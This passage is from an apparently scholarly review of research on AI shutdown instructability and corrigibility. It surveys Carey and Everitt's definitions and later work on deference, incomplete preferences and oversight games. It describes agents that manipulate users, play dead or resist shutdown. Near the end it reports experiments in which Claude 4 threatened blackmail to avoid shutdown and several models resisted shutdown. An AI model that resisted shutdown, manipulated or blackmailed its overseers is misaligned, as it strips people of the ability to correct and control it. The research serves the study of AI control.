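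The respectful policy does not need a good prior. The two models differ only in what manipulation does to the report, so a system that never manipulates scores 2/3 in both. The policy is also shutdown instructable, because it switches off whenever the report is 0. The paper's best argument for respecting instructions, even when a system expects to do better by other means, is that the system then does not have to understand what effects its manipulation would have.

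Carey and Everitt also conclude from Example 26 that CIRL's policy can obstruct the human even under changes that preserve vigilance. They state that the user is vigilant in both models. With the repaired utility that is false, because the user in the first row of the table wants the system off and suffers from its running, but reports 2. With the printed utility the user counts as vigilant, but there is no harm.

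The conclusion still holds by Theorem 14, which shows that every disobedient policy obstructs some vigilant user. CIRL's policy is disobedient because it runs service 2 when it hears a shutdown request. To construct a vigilant user whom it obstructs, suppose that model A is true, so CIRL reads every report correctly, but that the user loses 10 whenever the system ignores a shutdown request. The three cases are now worth 0, 2 and −10, which average −8/3. The user is still vigilant, because the only harmful case is the one in which the user asks for shutdown.

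### Constrained optimisation

The fourth algorithm is Carey and Everitt's own. It maximises any reward R the designer chooses, but only over policies that satisfy three constraints: obedience, ensured vigilance and caution.

By Proposition 19, the algorithm returns a shutdown-instructable policy if any policy satisfies the constraints. The proof is immediate because the constraints are the definition of shutdown instructability. The condition is also easy to meet, since at least one policy satisfies the constraints whenever the system can switch itself off at once without doing any harm.

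The chatbot example shows what the constraints achieve. Suppose R is still the time people spend talking to the bot. Without constraints, the bot never shuts down, and the user's expected utility is 0 because unwelcome conversations cancel out welcome ones. Under the obedience constraint, it can either do as it is told or always shut down. Vigilance rules out manipulating the user and then doing as it is told. Of the remaining policies, respect-obey produces the most conversation, so the algorithm chooses it, even though R does not measure the user's welfare. If the designer imposed shutdown alignment instead, manipulate-invert would also be allowed and would score as well as respect-obey.

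The main objection, which Carey and Everitt raise themselves, is that vigilance and caution are defined in terms of U, the human's true utility function, so a system cannot check these constraints directly unless it has U and an accurate model of the world. A designer who had U could build a system that maximises it, and instructions would be unnecessary or at least much less useful, though they might still help with non-obstruction if the human's values changed. Moreover, corrigibility was meant to protect people from mistakes in the utility function, and an algorithm that takes the correct utility function as an input does not do that.

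They reply that designers can approximate the constraints without knowing everything the human values. To promote vigilance, they suggest having AI advisers debate the merits of a plan and training a system to explain the consequences of its plans to the human. Indifference methods could remove the incentive to lie, and interpretability tools, which examine a system's internal workings, could detect lies.

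To make an AI cautious, Carey and Everitt suggest penalties that favour actions with small or reversible effects. Such a penalty might have stopped the AI that took over a town's power supply from dismantling the old controls, even if it had no information about what the townspeople valued. But it would not guarantee caution, because the size of an effect is only a rough guide to how much people mind it.

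Obedience does not depend on the human's values, but the system has to understand what shutdown means. For a simple machine, it means unplugging it. Abruptly shutting down a system that runs an electricity network could be dangerous, and shutting down one that has handed its work to other agents could achieve nothing. Carey and Everitt write that a system should ideally stop influencing the world and responsibly return control to the user. They add that the question of what shutdown should involve has received little attention.

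The approximations do not inherit Proposition 19's guarantee. Carey and Everitt expect existing methods to fall short in some cases, because the definition requires vigilance with probability 1. Extending the proof of Proposition 6 slightly gives a bound that is not in the paper. If an obedient system has probability ε of failing to ensure vigilance, and running when it should have stopped never makes the human worse off by more than B, the human's expected loss relative to shutdown is at most εB. A small ε may be good enough for a chatbot that wastes people's time, but if B is a catastrophe, ε has to be tiny, and nobody has shown that debate or interpretability can achieve that. A year after the paper, Carey's thesis still listed as an open problem how to give an AI system an incentive to tell its overseer everything the overseer needs to know to stay vigilant.

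## How later researchers used and disputed the paper

*Human Control* appears to have drawn little detailed discussion. In the 2024 thesis, Carey wrote that the paper's impact was "not yet demonstrated" but that its definition could become a reference point for judging other proposals. One later paper compares the definition with a weaker one, and another borrows the main guarantee of Carey and Everitt's definition. Other researchers cite *Human Control* only in passing, or work on the same problem without mentioning it.

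### Whether safe behaviour carries over to new settings

A developer who tests whether a system shuts down safely does so in one setting and then releases it into another. Carey and Everitt considered changes in the human's values but not in the environment. Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna (2024), in *Quantifying Stability of Non-Power-Seeking in Artificial Agents*, studied changes in the environment for a simpler property. Their agent moves through a set of states, including "safe states" that it can never leave, such as being off. Roughly, the agent is safe if it ends up in one of these safe states.

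Gunter and colleagues call shutdown instructability "stronger and more nuanced" than their own definition. Their definition allows an agent to resist shutdown for a while, even by improperly influencing the human's decision, as long as it shuts down later. A modeller can tighten it by counting a state as safe only if, for example, the agent shut down within five minutes or did no harm by shutting down.

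Their first result is about agents that score close to the best possible. Suppose that in the test environment every policy within ε of the best score reaches a safe state in fewer than N steps on average. Then in any sufficiently similar environment, every policy within ε/2 of the best score does so in fewer than N + 1 steps, unless it "plays dead". An agent plays dead if it enters a state that closely resembles a safe state but that it can leave again. Adding such a state can change the environment by an arbitrarily small amount and still turn an agent that always shut down into one that never does. A second result, for systems such as language models, limits how fast the probability of shutdown can fall as the inputs move away from those tested.

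A developer can use these results to judge how far to trust an agent already known to be safe, but not to build one. The results also do not cover obedience or vigilance. The exact definition of vigilance would not hold under small changes. If the human lets the AI run when running and shutting down are equally good, making running even slightly worse turns that choice into a lapse in vigilance. But the loss would be just as slight, so the human's benefit could decline gradually even where the definition is no longer met.

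### Nayebi's five objectives

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, objects that Carey and Everitt assume access to "an explicit human utility baseline", which makes their approach hard to use in practice. They had raised much the same difficulty about their own algorithm. Nayebi instead gives an assistant five separate objectives, in order of priority:

1. Wait for the human's approval before acting.
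2. Keep the off switch working.
3. Send no false messages.
4. Avoid large or irreversible effects.
5. Earn the ordinary reward for the task.

The assistant maximises a weighted sum of the five scores, α₁U₁ + … + α₅U₅. Waiting scores 1 on the first objective and any other move scores −1, so failing to wait costs 2α₁. The weights have to satisfy

2α₁ > 2α₃ + α₄ + 2Bα₅,

where B is the largest possible size of the task reward. The right-hand side is the most that the assistant could gain in truthfulness, low impact and task reward by not waiting, so it always waits. The robot in the off-switch game defers because it is unsure and expects the human to choose well. This assistant defers whatever it believes and however irrational the human is. It even has to ask for approval when it knows that the action is bad, because switching itself off also costs 2α₁.

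Deference does not guarantee that the human benefits, so Nayebi relies on Proposition 6, the result that every shutdown-instructable policy is beneficial. The assistant is obedient by design, and Nayebi assumes that the human is vigilant and that shutdown does no harm on average. Together, these conditions imply that the human benefits. Nayebi's workshop version, published in February 2026, keeps both the objection and this proof.

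Carey and Everitt make the AI responsible for the human's vigilance, since an instructable policy has to ensure it. Nayebi instead assumes that the human is vigilant, and none of the five objectives ensures this. The third objective penalises false statements but not silence, so an assistant that sends no message receives the maximum score on it.

As an example that is not from the paper, suppose an action is worth 1 to the user in four cases out of five and −10 in the fifth. The assistant knows which case it is in, but its task reward does not count the harm. The assistant waits for approval and says nothing. A user who takes silence as a good sign approves every request and averages 0.8 − 2 = −1.2. A vigilant user would refuse every such request, but the assistant has no reason to make the user vigilant.

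If the task reward counted the harm, the fifth objective would give the assistant a reason to warn the user. But the task reward would have to measure what the user values, which would bring back the utility baseline that Nayebi objects to. The guarantee has the same problem, because it measures human benefit by the expected task reward.

Nayebi also proves that corrigibility and human benefit are logically independent. This is consistent with Proposition 6, because corrigibility here describes only the assistant, while shutdown instructability also involves the human and the consequences of shutdown. An assistant that always asks is corrigible even if its user carelessly approves harmful actions, but Proposition 6 does not apply to that user, who is not vigilant. Conversely, a disobedient system can be beneficial, as the manipulate-invert chatbot is, and Carey and Everitt never claimed otherwise.

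### Obstacles to applying the theory

Carey and Everitt hoped that a definition based on behaviour would be easier to test than one based on intent. Nayebi proves that if an attacker can modify an agent in any way, no general test can decide whether the modified agent will ever violate corrigibility. Such a test could also decide whether an arbitrary program ever stops (the halting problem), which is known to be impossible. However, an efficient randomised test can check for violations over a fixed number of steps.

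Carey's thesis describes more ordinary obstacles, most of which apply to the causal study of AI incentives in general. Only a handful of researchers had used these ideas in experiments. Applying them also requires causal knowledge. To stop a recommender system from manipulating its users' preferences, for example, a designer has to know either how the system models its own influence or how those preferences would develop without that influence. Most leading systems in 2024 did not use causal models, and any causal information they contained was scattered across their weights, where designers could not easily get at it. Carey added that a system redesigned for safety might perform worse.

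Another limitation, which matters directly for the shutdown problem, is that a causal graph can show that an incentive is absent, but not how strong it is if it is present. Carey noted that obedience, vigilance and caution depend on exactly how one variable responds to another. For instance, the respectful chatbot and the manipulative one can share the same graph and differ only in their policies. Carey therefore recommended that researchers start from a safety problem and use incentive concepts where they help, instead of developing the concepts first and then looking for applications. Some questions have little to do with incentives. For example, an AI might be unable to explain its reasons even if it would gain by doing so, leaving its overseer with less information.

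### Private information and repeated decisions

The original off-switch theorem assumes that the human knows whether the robot's action is good. Garber and colleagues (2025) studied a version in which the robot and the human can each see things the other cannot. As Nayebi reports, they found that giving the human more information can make the robot less willing to wait, because waiting gives the human information.

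This can happen in the following example, which is not from either paper. Seven cases in ten are routine, and in those the robot's action is worth 4. The rest are delicate, and in those the action is equally likely to be worth 4 or −6. Only the robot can tell which cases are routine.

If the human knows nothing more, the robot switches itself off in delicate cases, where acting is worth −1 on average. In routine cases it loses nothing by asking first, since the human will approve.

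Suppose that the human can see a warning sign. In delicate cases it marks the bad actions, but it also appears in half of the routine cases, where it means nothing. The best arrangement is for the robot to handle routine cases without asking and to ask only in delicate ones, and for the human to refuse whenever the sign appears. If the robot asked in routine cases too, the human would mistake them for delicate ones and block half of them. The average payoff rises from 2.8 to 3.4, but the share of cases in which the robot asks falls from 70% to 30%.

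In Carey and Everitt's terms, this robot is beneficial but not obedient, since nobody can stop it in a routine case. Nayebi's assistant would ask every time. Because it can send messages, it could also tell the human which cases are routine.

Overman and Bayati (2025), in *The Oversight Game*, extend the off-switch game to many rounds. In each round, the AI chooses whether to act alone or ask, and the human simultaneously chooses whether to trust it or oversee it. The human can intervene only if the AI asks and the human is overseeing. Their main guarantee is that any move towards autonomy that benefits the AI cannot harm the human, provided that the two players' incentives follow a shared measure of value and that asking carries a penalty for the AI. They treat these conditions as specifications for the designer to build in. In their experiments, two language models playing the AI and the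 human learned to ask and to oversee mainly at risky moments, which reduced safety violations.

This approach could reduce the constant supervision that shutdown instructability requires. However, it gives up obedience, because a human has no way to stop an AI that has not asked.

### Changing what the agent wants

Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, lists *Human Control* in a footnote among earlier work, but approaches the problem from the agent's preferences. Three theorems show why an agent might interfere with a shutdown button:

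- Under six conditions, most of them standard assumptions about rational choice, an agent that prefers the button to stay unpressed will try to prevent the pressing. One that prefers the button pressed will try to cause it.
- An agent with complete preferences, meaning that it can rank any two options or is exactly indifferent between them, will usually have a preference about the button.
- The more patient an agent is, the more it will sacrifice now to influence the button later.

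Thornley illustrates the second theorem with an agent that discovers between 0 and 5 facts in either a short life or a long one. When two lives are the same length, it always prefers the one with more facts. The agent can be indifferent in at most six of the 36 possible pairings of a short life with a long one. In the rest, it has a reason to seek or avoid shutdown.

The first theorem does not contradict the off-switch theorem. Thornley assumes that interfering with the button changes only the chance of a press, not what the agent can expect if the button stays unpressed. This assumption does not hold in the off-switch game, where the robot can infer the human's approval from an unpressed button if it has waited, but not if it has disabled the switch.

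Since the second theorem depends on complete preferences, Thornley proposes agents whose preferences are incomplete. As Thorstad (2026) describes the design in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, an agent has preferences only between histories of the same length. Cullen and colleagues trained such agents in simple grid worlds to choose at random between shorter and longer runs. Thorstad objects that this can greatly reduce performance, because the agent will choose the shorter run much of the time even when it could collect far more coins in the longer one.

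Shutdown instructability does not require that sacrifice, because an instructable agent may prefer to keep running as long as it obeys, keeps its human vigilant and is cautious. But an agent that does not care when it shuts down could still mislead its user for some other gain, as the indifferent agents in the previous section did.

Conitzer, who cites *Human Control* among approaches that depend on human judgment, explores giving an AI the primary goal of being shut down. A weak inner barrier would separate the AI from its off switch, so that any AI with dangerous abilities could get through and switch itself off. A less capable AI would fail and turn to its secondary goal of being useful. This would reduce the need for a vigilant human, but Conitzer worries that people might come to depend on a system that one day gets through the barrier and shuts itself off. The design would then not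 satisfy the caution condition.

In *Corrigibility as a Singular Target*, Potham and Harms (2025) propose making corrigibility itself the goal, by building systems whose overriding objective is to empower designated humans to guide, correct and control them. Max Harms argues in *0. CAST* that obedience, openness and willingness to be shut down all follow from this one simple concept, which makes it a better target than a collection of separate requirements. The proposal is broader than shutdown instructability, under which an AI that cures cancer may manipulate people into giving it more computing power. An AI that aimed to keep people in control would have a reason not to. But the proposal depends on what counts as empowering someone, whereas Carey and Everitt's three conditions have exact definitions. Harms told Robert Wiblin in an interview that the plan is "extremely dangerous" and that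 effectively nobody works full-time on corrigibility, which may help explain why *Human Control* has had so few detailed responses.

### A shutdown request as evidence

Thorstad, who does not cite *Human Control*, doubts that these theorems show shutdown to be hard in the cases that matter most, where an AI is about to cause a catastrophe. An agent may prefer to keep running but still prefer to stop once someone asks it to. Thorstad compares such an agent to a dog that wants to eat something disgusting but drops it when told. The request is evidence that continuing could cause a catastrophe, which would be so bad that even a modest rise in its probability should persuade many agents to stop. An agent that cares about human preferences also has a reason not to defy the request that doesn't depend on the consequences.

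Thorstad sees cooperative inverse reinforcement learning as one application of the first point, but notes that Sven Neth's *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (2025) disputes it. Thorstad argues that defending the pessimistic view would require showing that future agents will be badly confused about human preferences or largely indifferent to them, even when people state those preferences emphatically.

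A calculation with invented numbers shows the strength of this argument and where it fails. Running the AI gains 1 if it is harmless and loses 50 if it is harmful. An honest and well-informed human asks for shutdown in 90% of harmful cases and 5% of harmless ones. A manipulated human asks for shutdown in 5% of cases, whether or not the AI is harmful.

| Agent's prior probability of harm | Human | Probability of harm after a request | Expected value of running | Agent's choice |
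|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | honest and informed | 15% | −6.8 | stops |
| 1 in 100,000 | honest and informed | 0.02% | +0.99 | carries on |
| 1% | manipulated | 1% | +0.49 | carries on |

The agent in the first row would have carried on without a request, but the request changes its decision, as Thorstad argues. The second agent considers harm so unlikely that the same request barely changes its estimate. With these numbers, any agent that starts with a probability of harm below about 1 in 900 will ignore the human. A larger possible loss lowers this threshold, to about 1 in 900,000 for a loss of 50,000, but only if the agent recognises the outcome as a loss. A robot with a flipped sign in its reward function, as in Carey's 2017 example, would instead count a larger loss as a larger gain.

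In the third row, the agent has a sound prior and reasons correctly. It carries on because manipulation, possibly its own, has made the request uninformative. Thorstad treats deception as outside the paper's scope, so the argument applies to agents whose overseers can still make an informed request. An agent that respects human preferences for their own sake might obey anyway, but that assumes something further about its values.

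Thorstad also considers experiments on shutdown. In one, Anthropic's Claude 4 inferred from fictional emails that a supervisor planned to shut it down, and threatened to reveal the supervisor's affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown. Nobody had asked the model to stop, so it had no request to treat as evidence. In the study that Thorstad examines most closely, Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen language models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. Three of the most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted in 88% to 95% of trials. When the prompt told them to comply with shutdown, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Telling Grok 4 to put shutdown above every other instruction lowered its rate to 2%. Researchers at Google DeepMind eliminated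 the resistance in three leading models by also explaining how to comply. The maths experiments support Thorstad's view that a clear request matters a great deal, but they measure obedience and don't test whether a model would keep its overseer well enough informed to know when to ask.
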